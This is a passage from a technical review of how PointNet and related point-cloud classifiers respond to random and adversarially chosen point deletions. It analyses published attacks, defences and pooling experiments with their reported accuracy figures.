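A few points can supply the maximum for many features, so max pooling can also be used to thin a point cloud before classification. The critical point layer does this in four steps.

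1. A small network, shared by all points, computes the features of each point.
2. Max pooling finds the largest value of each feature, and the layer records which point supplied it.
3. The layer removes repeated entries from this list and sorts the remaining points by how many features they hold.
4. It passes on the coordinates of the points at the top of the list and drops the rest.

Meyer and Reitmann (2026), in *Synthetic LiDAR Data Generation and Deterministic Downsampling for Point Cloud Classification*, used the layer to speed up classification on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer. They placed it in front of PointNet, trained both together on ModelNet40, and then froze the layer as a separate filter. The filter computes 1,024 features, but their maxima fell on only 40 to 60 points of a 1,024-point cloud, so the average critical point held the maxima of about 20 features.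 *Learning to Sample* found about eight times as many critical points in clouds of the same size. The size of the critical set therefore depends on training as well as on the object's shape.

With an output of 64 points, including duplicates where the filter found fewer, the combined network correctly classified 88.36% of 5,000 randomly drawn test clouds. PointNet on all 1,024 points reached 91.09%. A PointNet that Meyer and Reitmann trained on 64 randomly chosen points did slightly better than the filter, at 89.01%, so the filter's accuracy may not depend on its points being critical. An earlier method in *Learning to Sample* kept the points with the most features without training a special filter, but it worked only when it removed a small part of the cloud.

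The layer's practical advantages are that it always selects the same points from the same cloud and is faster than farthest-point sampling. Selecting 128 points on the Raspberry Pi took 1.96 milliseconds, compared with 5.73 milliseconds for farthest-point sampling. Random sampling took about 0.03 milliseconds even for 512 points.

Meyer and Reitmann also compared the selected points with those rated as helpful to the classification by LIME-3D, an explanation method that removes clusters of points and records how the output changes. The layer tended to select extremes and sharp boundaries, such as the edges of both wings. For all six objects they measured, three airplanes and three people, a random selection lay closer to LIME-3D's points than the layer's selection did. This measure favours random selections because they spread evenly over the object. Still, the result does not support the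 idea that points with many maxima matter most to the prediction.

The layer strengthens the exact invariance. It processes points separately and has no T-Net, so deleting any or all of the points it would drop anyway, more than 960 of 1,024, leaves its output unchanged. The classifier after it then receives the same input, so the guarantee holds even if that classifier has T-Nets. As with the basic PointNet, this holds only if nobody normalises the cloud again after the deletion. However, the prediction now depends entirely on 40 to 60 points, so an adversary has far fewer points to target.

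### PointNet with half its points missing

Qi and colleagues ran their deletion test on the basic network without T-Nets, the version that fits the theorem. Trained on clouds of 1,024 points, it reached 87.1% accuracy. When half the points were removed at test time, accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points under random sampling and by 2.4 under furthest (farthest-point) sampling. Their description doesn't make clear whether furthest sampling chose the original 1,024 points or the 512 that remained. In either case, the network lost less accuracy when the remaining points covered the surface more evenly than a purely random selection.

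A second test compared PointNet with VoxNet, a grid-based network that used 32 × 32 × 32 cells. Both trained on the same 1,024-point clouds, but VoxNet had the advantage of averaging its scores over 12 views of each object, while PointNet used one. When half the points were deleted at random, VoxNet's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 46.0%, while PointNet's fell by only 3.7 percentage points. Others have found similarly small losses for PointNet, including Wicker and Kwiatkowska, who used random deletion as a baseline for their attack.

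VoxNet's accuracy probably drops because thinning the cloud empties many cells. At 1,024 points, a cell on the surface often contains only one point, and deleting it leaves a hole in a surface that was closed during training. PointNet does not divide the cloud into cells, so it avoids this problem. But the two networks differ in nearly every respect, so the comparison does not show that max pooling causes the difference in robustness.

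Qi and colleagues nevertheless credited the critical points, arguing that PointNet learns to summarise a shape by a small collection of them and is "thus" very robust to missing data. Meyer and Reitmann repeated this explanation in 2026 and wrote that the test had proved PointNet highly robust as long as the critical points remain.

### Where the tolerance ends

A laser scan of a distant object can lose far more than half the points, leaving only a few dozen. Ben Jmaa and Chaieb (*Low-Density 3D Point Cloud Classification*, 2026) trained four newer networks on full ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points and tested them on random subsets of decreasing size, down to 64 points.

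| Network | Accuracy with 1,024 points | Accuracy with 64 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PointNet++ | 92.4% | 35.5% |
| Point-TnT | 92.8% | 38.2% |
| DGCNN | 93.3% | 4.6% |
| PointMLP | 94.1% | 4.3% |

Accuracy fell most steeply below 160 points. At 64 points, PointNet++ and the transformer network Point-TnT kept some of their accuracy, but DGCNN and PointMLP did little better than the 2.5% expected from guessing uniformly among 40 classes. PointMLP was the most accurate of the four on full clouds but the least accurate on sparse ones, so accuracy on complete data is a poor predictor of tolerance to missing points.

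All four networks combine each point with its neighbours, and deleting points changes those neighbourhoods. DGCNN's 20 neighbours make up 2% of a cloud of 1,024 points but almost a third of a cloud of 64, so each neighbourhood in the smaller cloud covers a large part of the object, whereas the network was trained on small patches.

PointNet++ has the opposite problem, because its first stage collects neighbours within a fixed radius of 0.2. If points cover a sphere of radius 1 evenly, a ball of radius r around one of them contains r²/4 of the surface. With r = 0.2 that is 1%, or about ten points in a cloud of 1,024 but fewer than one in a cloud of 64. Most neighbourhoods in the sparse cloud then contain only their own centre.

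Ben Jmaa and Chaieb addressed this with LD-PointNet++, which uses a radius of 0.8 and at most 64 neighbours. On the same sphere, this radius covers 16% of the surface, which again gives about ten neighbours when the cloud has 64 points. LD-PointNet++ reached 90.1% on 64 points without training on sparse clouds. It max-pools each neighbourhood, as PointNet++ does, so max pooling alone does not determine whether a network stays accurate on thinned clouds, and the radius matters a great deal.

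Unlike Ben Jmaa and Chaieb, Meyer and Reitmann tested the original PointNet. Their network was trained on clouds of 1,024 points. With seven-eighths of the points removed, leaving 128, its accuracy was 87.88%, only 3.2 percentage points below its accuracy on full clouds. With about 98% removed, leaving 16, its accuracy fell to 18.68%.

The failure at 16 points does not mean that 16 points contain too little information. Meyer and Reitmann also trained a separate PointNet for each cloud size, using random subsets of the original points. They believed they were the first to test this, but *Learning to Sample* reported the same kind of experiment in 2018.

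| Points in the test cloud | Trained on 1,024 points (Meyer and Reitmann) | Trained on the same number of points (Meyer and Reitmann) | Trained on the same number of points (*Learning to Sample*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 91.1% | 91.1% | 89.2% |
| 128 | 87.9% | 89.9% | 86.2% |
| 64 | not reported | 89.0% | 81.5% |
| 16 | 18.7% | 83.0% | 65.8% |

The two sets of retrained networks differ by 17 percentage points in the last row, so details of the training evidently matter. The difference may come from whether the program draws a new random subset each time it shows an object to the network. But even the lower figure is far above 18.7%. Most of the loss at 16 points comes from the mismatch between training and test clouds, and retraining removes much of it.

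Accuracy can also drop when the test clouds are denser than the training clouds. *Learning to Sample* trained PointNet on 32 points per cloud, where it reached 82.2% accuracy, and then tested it on the full 1,024 points, where accuracy fell to 46.6%. Adding points never lowers a pooled value and deleting points never raises one, so a change in density shifts the pooled feature in a consistent direction. A head trained at one density therefore receives values outside its usual range at another.

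Random thinning also leaves the whole object covered, which a real scanner does not. Meyer and Reitmann simulated laser scans of the ModelNet40 objects, using one fixed scanner and one that recorded each object from four sides. The PointNet that had trained on clean, complete clouds scored only 4.8% on noise-free scans from the fixed scanner and 2.3% on those from the other. (They did not report results for the critical point layer on these scans.)

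This collapse probably has other causes besides missing surfaces. Networks trained on one kind of scan also failed on the other, with accuracies of 8.8% and 15.7%, so differences in scale, position or density may contribute. But when Meyer and Reitmann trained and tested PointNet on noise-free scans from the fixed scanner, it still reached only 71.5%, compared with the 83.0% that another PointNet achieved with 16 random points from all over the object. Having points on every side of an object therefore seems to matter more for recognising it than having many points.

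### Why exact invariance cannot explain the results

The theorem protects a prediction if all the critical points survive. Suppose that a cloud of n points has c critical points and that a test deletes t points at random. The probability that none of the deleted points is critical is

P = C(n − c, t) / C(n, t),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b objects from a. The table applies this formula to the measured critical sets, taking 475 as the middle of Wicker and Kwiatkowska's range and 50 as the middle of the range for the critical point layer.

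| Critical points / all points | 1 deletion | 10 deletions | 50 deletions | Half the cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 475 / 2,048 | 77% | 7% | 0.0002% | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 429 / 1,024 | 58% | 0.4% | below 10⁻¹⁰ | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 50 / 1,024 | 95% | 60% | 8% | below 10⁻¹⁵ |

In a typical cloud, 475 of the 2,048 points are critical, so three random deletions are more likely than not to remove at least one critical point. Ten deletions miss the critical set only about 7% of the time. Deleting half the cloud removes about 237 critical points, and the chance of missing them all is practically zero. Even the unusually small critical sets of the trained filter would almost never survive this intact.

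Exact invariance alone would therefore have given PointNet no protection in the tests with half the points missing, yet its accuracy stayed within 4 percentage points of its accuracy on the full clouds. The explanation that Qi and colleagues gave, and that Meyer and Reitmann repeated, cannot be right as it stands, because the critical points did not remain and the network still classified most objects correctly.

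*Learning to Sample* provides more direct evidence, finding that accuracy fell only slightly after deleting the whole critical set, even though doing so lowers every pooled value except where several points share the maximum. Something that still works after the pooled feature has changed must therefore protect the prediction.

### Runner-up values and slack in the margin

Part of the protection comes from the points that take over when a maximum disappears. If a test keeps k of n points at random, then the average rank that a feature's largest surviving value had in the original cloud is

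(n + 1) / (k + 1),

where rank 1 is the original maximum and rank 2 is the runner-up. This holds for every feature, whatever the network has learned, as long as there are no ties.

With 512 of 1,024 points left, the largest remaining value for a feature has an average rank of 2 among its original values. Half of the features keep their original maximum, a quarter fall to the second-largest value, and an eighth fall to the third-largest. Only about one feature in a thousand falls below its tenth-largest value. Randomly deleting half the cloud therefore changes hundreds of pooled values, but nearly all of the replacements rank close to the original maximum.

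The same formula gives an average rank of about 8 for 128 points, 16 for 64 points and 60 for 16 points. Assuming that Meyer and Reitmann thinned their test clouds at random, as they did for training, seven-eighths of the features had lost their maximum at 128 points, yet accuracy was still 87.9%. At 16 points, accuracy was 18.7%. One would expect these results if the top ten or so values of a typical feature were nearly interchangeable and the sixtieth were much lower.

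Ranks alone do not establish this, because the runner-up could be far below the maximum. How far a pooled value falls depends on the feature and the shape. A feature that responds to a broad region of a tabletop may have dozens of points with nearly the same value, while one that responds to the tip of an antenna may have a single high value and then a steep drop. The regions that Qi and colleagues plotted and the nearly random choice of critical points on smooth surfaces suggest that features of the first kind are common. The better result with furthest sampling is also consistent with this, since a more even selection is less likely to leave a deleted point without a close neighbour.

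The other part of the protection is the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. A prediction changes only if the fall in the pooled values uses up the whole margin. For small changes, the effect on the margin is approximately

change in margin ≈ −Σ_j g_j · (u_j(S) − u_j(S∖D)),

where g_j measures how strongly the margin depends on feature j. A confidently classified airplane may lose many small amounts from its pooled feature and remain far from any other class. A plant that the network can barely distinguish from a flower pot may change class after a much smaller loss.

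The terms in this sum also partly cancel, because lowering a feature that supported the predicted class reduces the margin, while lowering one that supported a rival class increases it. Suppose, for example, that 500 pooled values fall and that each fall moves the margin by the same small amount, up or down with equal probability and independently of the others. The typical net change is then √500, or about 22, times that amount, compared with 500 times if all the changes had gone in the same direction.

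These sources of protection can compensate for each other. A network with a large margin can tolerate steep falls in the pooled values, while a small margin can be enough if the runner-up values are close to the maxima. Accuracy after deletion reflects only the combined effect, so separating them would require recording how far the pooled values fall for each cloud and how much of the margin is lost as a result.

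### What random trials miss about the worst case

Random trials can limit the estimate of how often deletion changes a prediction. If an experimenter deletes ten random points from a cloud 1,000 times and the prediction never changes, then with 95% confidence the probability of a change is below about 0.3%. In a cloud of 1,024 points, up to about 10²¹ sets of ten points could still change the prediction. A million trials with no change would lower the limit a thousandfold, to about 10¹⁸ sets.

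The explanation in terms of runner-up values also shows what a harmful set might look like. Suppose that a feature responds to a small patch of the surface containing 20 points with nearly equal high values. Random deletion of half the cloud removes all 20 less than once in a million trials, so in practice at least one survives and keeps the pooled value high. An adversary can delete exactly those 20 points, which are only 2% of the cloud, and the pooled value then falls to the highest value among the remaining points. The cancellation between features is also unreliable against an adversary, who can look for points whose deletion mainly lowers the features that support the predicted class.

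The choice of points can greatly affect accuracy even when the number of points is fixed. *Learning to Sample* trained a second network, S-NET, to select the points that would help a fixed PointNet most. With 32 points per cloud, PointNet's accuracy was 34.2 percentage points higher on S-NET's selection than on one from farthest-point sampling. This difference does not measure the worst case, because S-NET was trained to choose helpful points. But it shows that accuracy can vary widely between subsets of the same size, and a test that selects subsets at random averages over this variation.

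## Attacks that choose which points to delete

An attacker uses a rule to choose which points to delete, rather than deleting them at random. Most of the evidence on such attacks comes from four rules that three research groups published in 2018 and 2019. The rules rank points by how many feature maxima they hold, by the gradient of the loss, by trial deletions, or by an estimate of how much the correct class's score would fall.

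All four attacks are greedy. They delete the one or few points that look most damaging, reassess the remaining cloud, and repeat until the budget runs out or the prediction changes. A greedy search can miss a more damaging combination of points, so the accuracy remaining after one of these attacks is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

### Counting feature maxima

If the critical set determines the output, a natural guess is that a point that supplies the maximum for many features matters more than a point that supplies it for few. Zheng and colleagues used this guess to design an attack on PointNet.

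1. Run the network and record which point attains the maximum of each feature.
2. Count the features that each point holds, and delete the points with the highest counts.
3. Repeat on the remaining cloud until the budget runs out.

In the five-point cloud used earlier, a, b and c each hold one maximum, so they tie on this count. Once a is deleted, b holds two of the three maxima and becomes the next target.

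Zheng and colleagues also tried deleting critical points at random, and making all the deletions at once instead of in rounds. Repeating the count each round and deleting only points with at least two maxima lowered accuracy the most. Deleting 200 of the 1,024 points this way left PointNet with 58.1% accuracy on ModelNet40, compared with 87.7% after 200 random deletions. The rule works only on networks where a single point supplies each pooled value, so they could not use it on PointNet++ or DGCNN.

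### The saliency map

The second attack in the same paper works for any network that has gradients. Zheng and colleagues define the contribution of a point x as L(S∖{x}) − L(S), the rise in the training loss for the true class when x is deleted from the cloud S. Measuring this directly takes one run of the network per point, and far more for sets of points. Deletion also has no gradient, because a point is either present or absent. They therefore replace deletion with moving the point gradually towards the centre of the cloud, where it should carry little information about the shape.

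1. Take the median of the x, y and z coordinates as the centre, and let r_i be the distance of point i from it. The median is less sensitive to stray points than the mean.
2. Moving point i inwards by a small distance δ changes the loss by about −(∂L/∂r_i) · δ.
3. Define a rescaled position ρ_i = r_i^(−α), with α > 0, which grows as the point approaches the centre. By the chain rule, ∂L/∂ρ_i = −(1/α) · (∂L/∂r_i) · r_i^(1+α).
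4. The factor 1/α is the same for every point, so dropping it leaves the ranking unchanged. The saliency score is s_i = −(∂L/∂r_i) · r_i^(1+α).

An attacker should delete the points with the highest scores, as the paper's text describes. Suppose that a point on a wing tip has r_i = 1 and ∂L/∂r_i = −0.02, which gives it a score of +0.02. Moving it outwards lowers the loss, so moving it inwards raises the loss, and deleting it should raise the loss too. The preprint's pseudocode seems to swap its two branches, because the attacking branch deletes the points with the lowest scores. Copying it literally would delete points whose removal should lower the loss, so accuracy would probably rise.

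With α = 0, the formula is −(∂L/∂r_i) · r_i, which extrapolates the slope over the whole distance to the centre. Zheng and colleagues set α = 1, which multiplies this by r_i once more. A point at distance 1 then scores four times as high as a point at distance 0.5 with the same slope, so the attack tends to delete points at the extremities of the object. Larger values of α made the attack slightly weaker.

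For the basic PointNet, the gradient has a simple form:

∂L/∂r_i = Σ_j (∂L/∂u_j) · (∂h_j/∂r_i), summed over the features j that point i holds.

A point with no maxima scores zero, so this attack also concentrates on critical points, but it ranks them differently.

Each deletion changes which points hold the maxima, so Zheng and colleagues deleted five points at a time and recomputed all the scores after each round. Deleting 200 points this way takes 40 rounds.

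### How much accuracy the saliency attack removes

Besides ModelNet40, Zheng and colleagues used 3D-MNIST, which contains point clouds made from images of handwritten digits. All clouds had 1,024 points. The random and attack columns show accuracy after 200 deletions. Where the random column gives a range, it covers all tests from 0 to 200 deletions. The last column gives the best accuracy they reached by deleting the lowest-scoring points.

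| Network and data | Random | Most maxima | Highest saliency | Lowest saliency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | 87.7% | 58.1% | 44.3% | 91.4% |
| PointNet++, ModelNet40 | 88–90% | not applicable | 58.5% | 91.1% |
| DGCNN, ModelNet40 | 89–91% | not applicable | 64.2% | 91.3% |
| PointNet, 3D-MNIST | 94.8% | 80.0% | 49.2% | almost 1 point above intact clouds |
| PointNet++, 3D-MNIST | 95–96% | not applicable | 59.5% | 97.2% |
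| DGCNN, 3D-MNIST | 96–97% | not applicable | 76.4% | 97.2% |

PointNet still classified more than 80% of the ModelNet40 clouds correctly after 600 of their 1,024 points were deleted at random, but almost none when the 600 points were chosen by saliency score.

Deleting low-scoring points corrected some wrong predictions, and Zheng and colleagues compare it to removing noise. However, this method can't improve classification when the true class is unknown, because the score depends on the loss for that class.

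Naderi, Dinesh and colleagues (2022), in *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, repeated the saliency attack on four networks, deleting ten points per round. They report success rates, which appear to be 100% minus accuracy, since they give one network both a success rate of 22.01% and an accuracy of 77.99%. The success rates would therefore include clouds that the network got wrong before any deletion. After the attack deleted 200 points, the converted accuracies were 33.0% for PointNet, 56.5% for DGCNN, 61.8% for PointNet++, and 64.1% for PointConv, which weights neighbouring points by their position and density. After 200 random deletions, all four networks had accuracies between 85.9% and 88.7%.

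PointNet is the most vulnerable network in both experiments, but DGCNN and PointNet++ swap ranks. Details of the training and the attack can therefore reverse a ranking, and I would not give much weight to a gap of five percentage points between two architectures. DGCNN's better result in the first experiment also may not reflect robustness alone. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) suspected that DGCNN's changing graph of neighbours disturbs the gradients, which would weaken any gradient-based attack on it. They were discussing attacks that move points, but the saliency score relies on the same gradients.

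### Why counting maxima is a weaker guide

The three invented points in the table show how misleading a count of maxima can be, because it ignores the head and the runner-up values. Sensitivity is the fall in the correct class's score per unit fall in a feature, and the gap is the difference between the maximum and the runner-up value.

| Point | Maxima held | Sensitivity per feature | Gap per feature | Total sensitivity | Estimated fall in score |
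| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 30 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.06 |
| Q | 3 | 2 | 0.02 | 6 | 0.12 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The count selects P, although deleting P does the least harm. A rule based on sensitivity selects Q. The count also has no sign, so it would still select P if P's features supported a rival class, even though deleting P would then help the classifier. The saliency score includes the sensitivity and its sign through ∂L/∂u_j, which probably explains much of its advantage over the count. It does not include the gap, because a gradient describes only a very small movement of the point and the runner-up takes over only after a larger one.

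The point-detachment attack of Zhang, Yang and colleagues includes both factors and would select R. It gives point i the importance

I_i = Σ_j g_j · (largest value of feature j − runner-up value), summed over the features that point i holds,

where g_j is the gradient of the correct class's output with respect to pooled feature j. This is the earlier estimate of the change in the margin, applied to a single deletion and to the correct class alone. The attack deletes the most important point, recomputes everything, and continues one point at a time.

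In theory this is the best of the three estimates, but the attack reduced accuracy the least at 200 deletions. Before any deletions, the PointNet in this experiment had 89.2% accuracy on ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points.

| Points deleted | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 86.5% | 83.9% | 78.9% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

The networks came from different training runs, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with the attacks. The importance formula also covers only the final pooling, although this PointNet had T-Nets. But the runner-up term may also weaken the attack over many deletions. Suppose that 20 neighbouring points have almost the same high value for an important feature. Deleting any one of them barely changes the pooled value, so each has an importance near zero and the attack deletes other points instead. The saliency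 attack ignores the gap between the highest value and the runner-up, so it may delete the point with the highest value, then its replacement, and so on until the whole patch is gone and the pooled value drops.

Deleting the second hundred points lowered accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points, which fits this explanation. Running both rules on the same trained network would test it properly.

### Iterative Salience Occlusion

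Wicker and Kwiatkowska tried to find the smallest deletion that changes a prediction. Their attack, Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO), uses trial deletions instead of an estimate.

1. Compute the critical set of the current cloud and put its points in some order.
2. Go through them one at a time. Delete a point if the network's confidence in the original class does not rise as a result.
3. If the prediction has not changed by the end of the list, compute the critical set of the remaining cloud and continue with the new critical points.
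4. Once the prediction is wrong, try putting each deleted point back. Keep it in the cloud if the prediction stays wrong without its deletion.
5. If time remains, start again from the full cloud with a different order.

Step 4 matters because a greedy search's early deletions often turn out to be unnecessary. Wicker and Kwiatkowska claim that ISO would find the smallest harmful deletion if it tried every order, and that it can work without access to the weights. In their tests, however, they gave it only two seconds per cloud on ModelNet10 and five on ModelNet40.

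The experiments tested PointNet and VoxNet on 200 objects from each ModelNet test set. The baseline deleted points in random order until the network made a mistake. The experiments also used 5,000 point clouds of single objects cut from KITTI, a collection of sensor recordings from a car in city traffic. The task there was to distinguish cars, trucks and everything else. Each cell gives the accuracy under random deletion, followed by accuracy under ISO.

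| Network and data | Intact | 25% deleted | 50% deleted | 75% deleted | 95% deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointNet, ModelNet10 | 86.1% | 84.0% / 27% | 83.0% / 5% | 79.2% / 0% | 60.2% / 0% |
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | 82.5% | 79.4% / 17.9% | 78.2% / 4.1% | 74.3% / 0% | 35.9% / 0% |
| PointNet, KITTI | 73.0% | 72.5% / 49.5% | 72.0% / 37.5% | 68.5% / 0% | 40.5% / 0% |
| VoxNet, ModelNet10 | 79.8% | 72.1% / 1.0% | 66.9% / 0% | 51.9% / 0% | 10.9% / 0% |
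| VoxNet, ModelNet40 | 76.1% | 60.9% / 0% | 39.1% / 0% | 12.3% / 0% | 2.0% / 0% |
| VoxNet, KITTI | 71.5% | 55.5% / 0% | 30.0% / 0% | 13.5% / 0% | 6.5% / 0% |

With 200 objects, the sampling error of a figure such as 17.9% is about 5 percentage points either way, much smaller than the gap between 17.9% and 79.4%. For some clouds, very few deletions were enough to cause a misclassification. PointNet classified a man in a winter coat as a plant after 32 of 2,048 points were deleted, and a car as a sofa after 26 changes.

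The paper's headline result, accuracy of 0% after deleting at most 6.5% of the input, comes from VoxNet on ModelNet40. PointNet tolerated much larger deletions. According to the discussion, every network fell below 10% accuracy once ISO could delete half of the data, but PointNet on KITTI still had 37.5% accuracy under that condition.

It is unclear why PointNet did better on KITTI. With three classes instead of 40, there are fewer wrong classes that the attack could cause the network to predict, and a laser scan of a car may contain less fine detail for the network to depend on.

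### Why accuracy does not collapse at once

PointNet still classified 17.9% of the ModelNet40 objects correctly when ISO could delete up to 512 points, a quarter of each 2,048-point cloud, even though a typical ModelNet cloud has fewer than 512 critical points. Wicker and Kwiatkowska describe a replacement effect in which other points become critical as critical points are deleted, so the attacker keeps having new points to target.

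ISO did far more damage than the one-step deletion of the whole critical set in *Learning to Sample*, which removed a larger share of each cloud but hardly lowered PointNet's accuracy. The experiments used different networks, but ISO probably did more damage mainly because it adapts. An attack that recomputes the critical set can also delete the points that become critical after earlier deletions, and it can focus its deletions on the features that matter to the prediction.

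In Zheng and colleagues' work, the saliency attack also became stronger with more rounds, and counting maxima worked best when done in rounds. Deleting the critical set only once is therefore a poor test of robustness to an adversary.

Wicker and Kwiatkowska suggest that a small critical set makes a network easier to attack, because the attacker has fewer points to consider. This is plausible, but their experiments do not isolate the effect of critical set size, because the critical sets in both ModelNet benchmarks were about the same size. A network with a small critical set could still be hard to attack if every critical point had a close substitute.

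### Why the deleted points form clusters

These attacks delete points concentrated in particular parts of the object. Zheng and colleagues found that the saliency attack always deleted clusters, such as the base of a lamp. Naderi and colleagues saw clusters on the tail, wings and tips of an airplane for PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. The point-detachment attack often deleted points on edges and corners.

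After an attack deletes the point that supplies a feature's maximum, a neighbouring point can take its place. That neighbour often has a similar gradient, so the attack selects it in the next round, and the deletions spread across the region to which the feature responds.

The object's shape and the score formula also affect which points score highly. Projecting parts can contain many maxima, and the factor r_i^(1+α) raises the scores of points far from the centre. Because the formula favours wing tips, their high scores are not independent evidence that the network relies on them.

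### Do the same points matter to other networks?

If an attack transfers, an adversary can use one network to choose which points to delete and then use the resulting cloud against another network. Zheng and colleagues attacked clouds using PointNet, tested PointNet++ and DGCNN on them, and reported that accuracy still fell considerably. Naderi and colleagues give results for 100 deletions per cloud, converted here to accuracy.

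| Network used to choose the points | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointConv |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (random deletion) | 86.2% | 88.3% | 89.8% | 89.0% |
| PointNet | 60.0% | 82.1% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| PointNet++ | 85.8% | 80.3% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| DGCNN | 81.5% | 81.0% | 74.5% | 82.5% |
| PointConv | 88.1% | 87.1% | 84.8% | 78.0% |

The attacks usually transfer weakly between networks. Deleting the points chosen on PointNet lowered PointNet's own accuracy by 26 percentage points more than random deletion did, but lowered the other networks' accuracy by only 5 to 7 percentage points more. Deleting points chosen on PointConv harmed PointNet no more than random deletion. Points chosen on DGCNN transferred best, and deleting them harmed PointNet++ almost as much as deleting points chosen on PointNet++ itself.

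Naderi and colleagues then tried to predict from geometry alone which points would be harmful to delete. They computed 14 properties of each point, including its distance from the centre, the number of points nearby, and its distance from the average of its neighbours. They used these properties in a linear regression to estimate the saliency score. They fitted the regression to scores from PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN and averaged the coefficients, so the attack needs no access to the model it targets.

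With 100 deletions, this attack reduced accuracy to 78.2% on PointNet, 82.5% on PointNet++, 77.9% on DGCNN and 81.9% on PointConv, which was not used to fit the attack. These results are within 4 percentage points of the saliency attack that uses the target's own gradients, except on PointNet. The attack took 0.06 seconds per cloud, compared with 1.41 for the saliency attack. Some regions of an object evidently matter to many classifiers, and an attacker can find them without knowing which classifier is in use. PointNet also has a weakness of its own that only an attack with access to a PointNet exploits fully.

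### Are the attacked clouds still recognisable?

One objection to these results is that the attack may change the object as well as mislead the classifier. A lamp without its base, for example, may no longer look like a lamp. Zheng and colleagues say that people also see some of their attacked clouds as other objects, and they show a bench missing 5% of its points as an example. By contrast, Zhang, Yang and colleagues say that the clouds their attack produces easily pass as normal to the human eye. Both claims rest on example pictures, which don't establish how often people would make the same mistakes as the network.

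The transfer results partly substitute for a study with people. With 100 points deleted to harm PointNet, PointNet scored 60.0% and PointNet++ scored 82.1% on the same clouds. Most of these clouds must still contain enough information to identify the object, so missing information cannot account for most of PointNet's loss. Missing information is a more plausible explanation at 200 deletions, where an attack can remove a fifth of the cloud from one or two places, and at the 50% and 75% levels in the ISO experiment. It is an unlikely explanation for the car that was classified as a sofa after 26 changes.

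A deletion certificate must cover every possible set of t deleted points, including sets that contain the only distinctive part of an object. When t is large enough to delete that part, no classifier could be certified on every cloud and still distinguish objects that differ only there. Certified accuracy well below 100% at t = 200 would therefore not always indicate a fault in the classifier.

### Detecting or repairing the damage

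Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried to detect attacked clouds by repeatedly shifting the points by small random amounts and measuring how much the class scores varied. When set to wrongly reject 5% of normal clouds, the method caught 65.7% of clouds with 20 deleted points and 54.3% of those with 40. Detection was harder with more deletions because the scores varied less. The researchers also tested the detector against attackers who knew about it, but only using attacks that move points, so its performance against deletion attacks by such attackers is unknown.

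Common methods for cleaning a cloud before classification can increase the damage from deleted points. Naderi and colleagues applied four of them to PointConv after a saliency attack with 100 deletions. Accuracy was 78.0% without cleaning, 65.1% after deleting further points at random, 69.3% after removing outliers, and 63.8% after removing outliers and then filling in new points. Researchers designed these methods mainly against added or shifted points, so it makes sense that they fail when too many points are already missing.

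The exception was IF-Defense, which raised accuracy to 84.4%, close to the 88.5% for intact clouds. According to Naderi and Bajić, the method estimates the object's surface with a separate network, pulls the remaining points towards that surface and spreads them out evenly. This may partly close the holes that a clustered deletion leaves, but it may not withstand an attacker who takes the repair into account.

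### Newer attacks and newer networks

Few attacks on point clouds have worked by deleting points. Of the 27 popular attacks that Naderi and Bajić list, only four do so, all versions of the saliency, ISO and point-detachment attacks. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) names deletion as one of three main types of attack, but notes that attacks that move points have received the most attention. *3D-ANC* (2025), a paper on defences, cites the 2019 publications of Zheng and colleagues and of Wicker and Kwiatkowska as its examples of deletion.

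Point rankings can also serve as a defence during training. *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training* (2025) ranks points by their Shapley values, which average a point's contribution over many combinations of other points, and removes the most influential ones from the training clouds. This method does not measure how well current architectures withstand the deletion of chosen points.

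Few, if any, deletion attacks on newer architectures seem to have been published in 2025 and 2026. The figures for PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and PointConv are therefore best treated as historical results, and they are weak evidence of how a recent network would perform against an attack designed for it.

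## Experiments that change the pooling or the training

PointNet loses more accuracy than PointNet++ or DGCNN when the deleted points are chosen deliberately, but the three networks differ in almost every layer, so this comparison can't show whether max pooling causes the loss. Several groups have run more informative experiments that change only the pooling function or the training and leave the rest of the network alone. Most of the pooling experiments measured robustness to moved or added points, though, so their results may not apply directly to deletion.

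### Moving a single point

Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, tried to change a prediction by moving just one point.

1. Estimate how much each point contributes to the predicted class, using integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual cloud.
2. Select the point with the largest contribution.
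3. Move it in small gradient steps that lower the score of the predicted class, and keep all other points fixed.
4. Every 25 steps, check the score, and add random noise to the point's position if the score has risen.

The attack succeeded on 98.7% of the clouds that PointNet had classified correctly, compared with 99.1% for PointNet++ and 90.9% for DGCNN. The moved point usually ends up far from the object, so an outlier filter can easily remove it.

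Tan and Kotthaus then replaced PointNet's final max pooling with three alternatives. The distance in the table is the Hausdorff distance, here roughly the distance from the moved point to the original cloud. Coordinates run from −1 to 1. The last column gives the number of points, out of 1,024, that contribute positively to the prediction.

| Pooling | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Distance | Supporting points |
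| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 87.1% | 98.7% | 0.86 | 397 |
| Average | 83.8% | 44.8% | 2.96 | 719 |
| Sum | 76.7% | 16.7% | 2.53 | 868 |
| Median | 74.5% | 0.9% | 0.10 | 548 |

The gain from sum pooling outweighs its lower clean accuracy. The product of the two rates is the share of all clouds still classified correctly under attack, which is about 64% with sum pooling and about 1% with max pooling.

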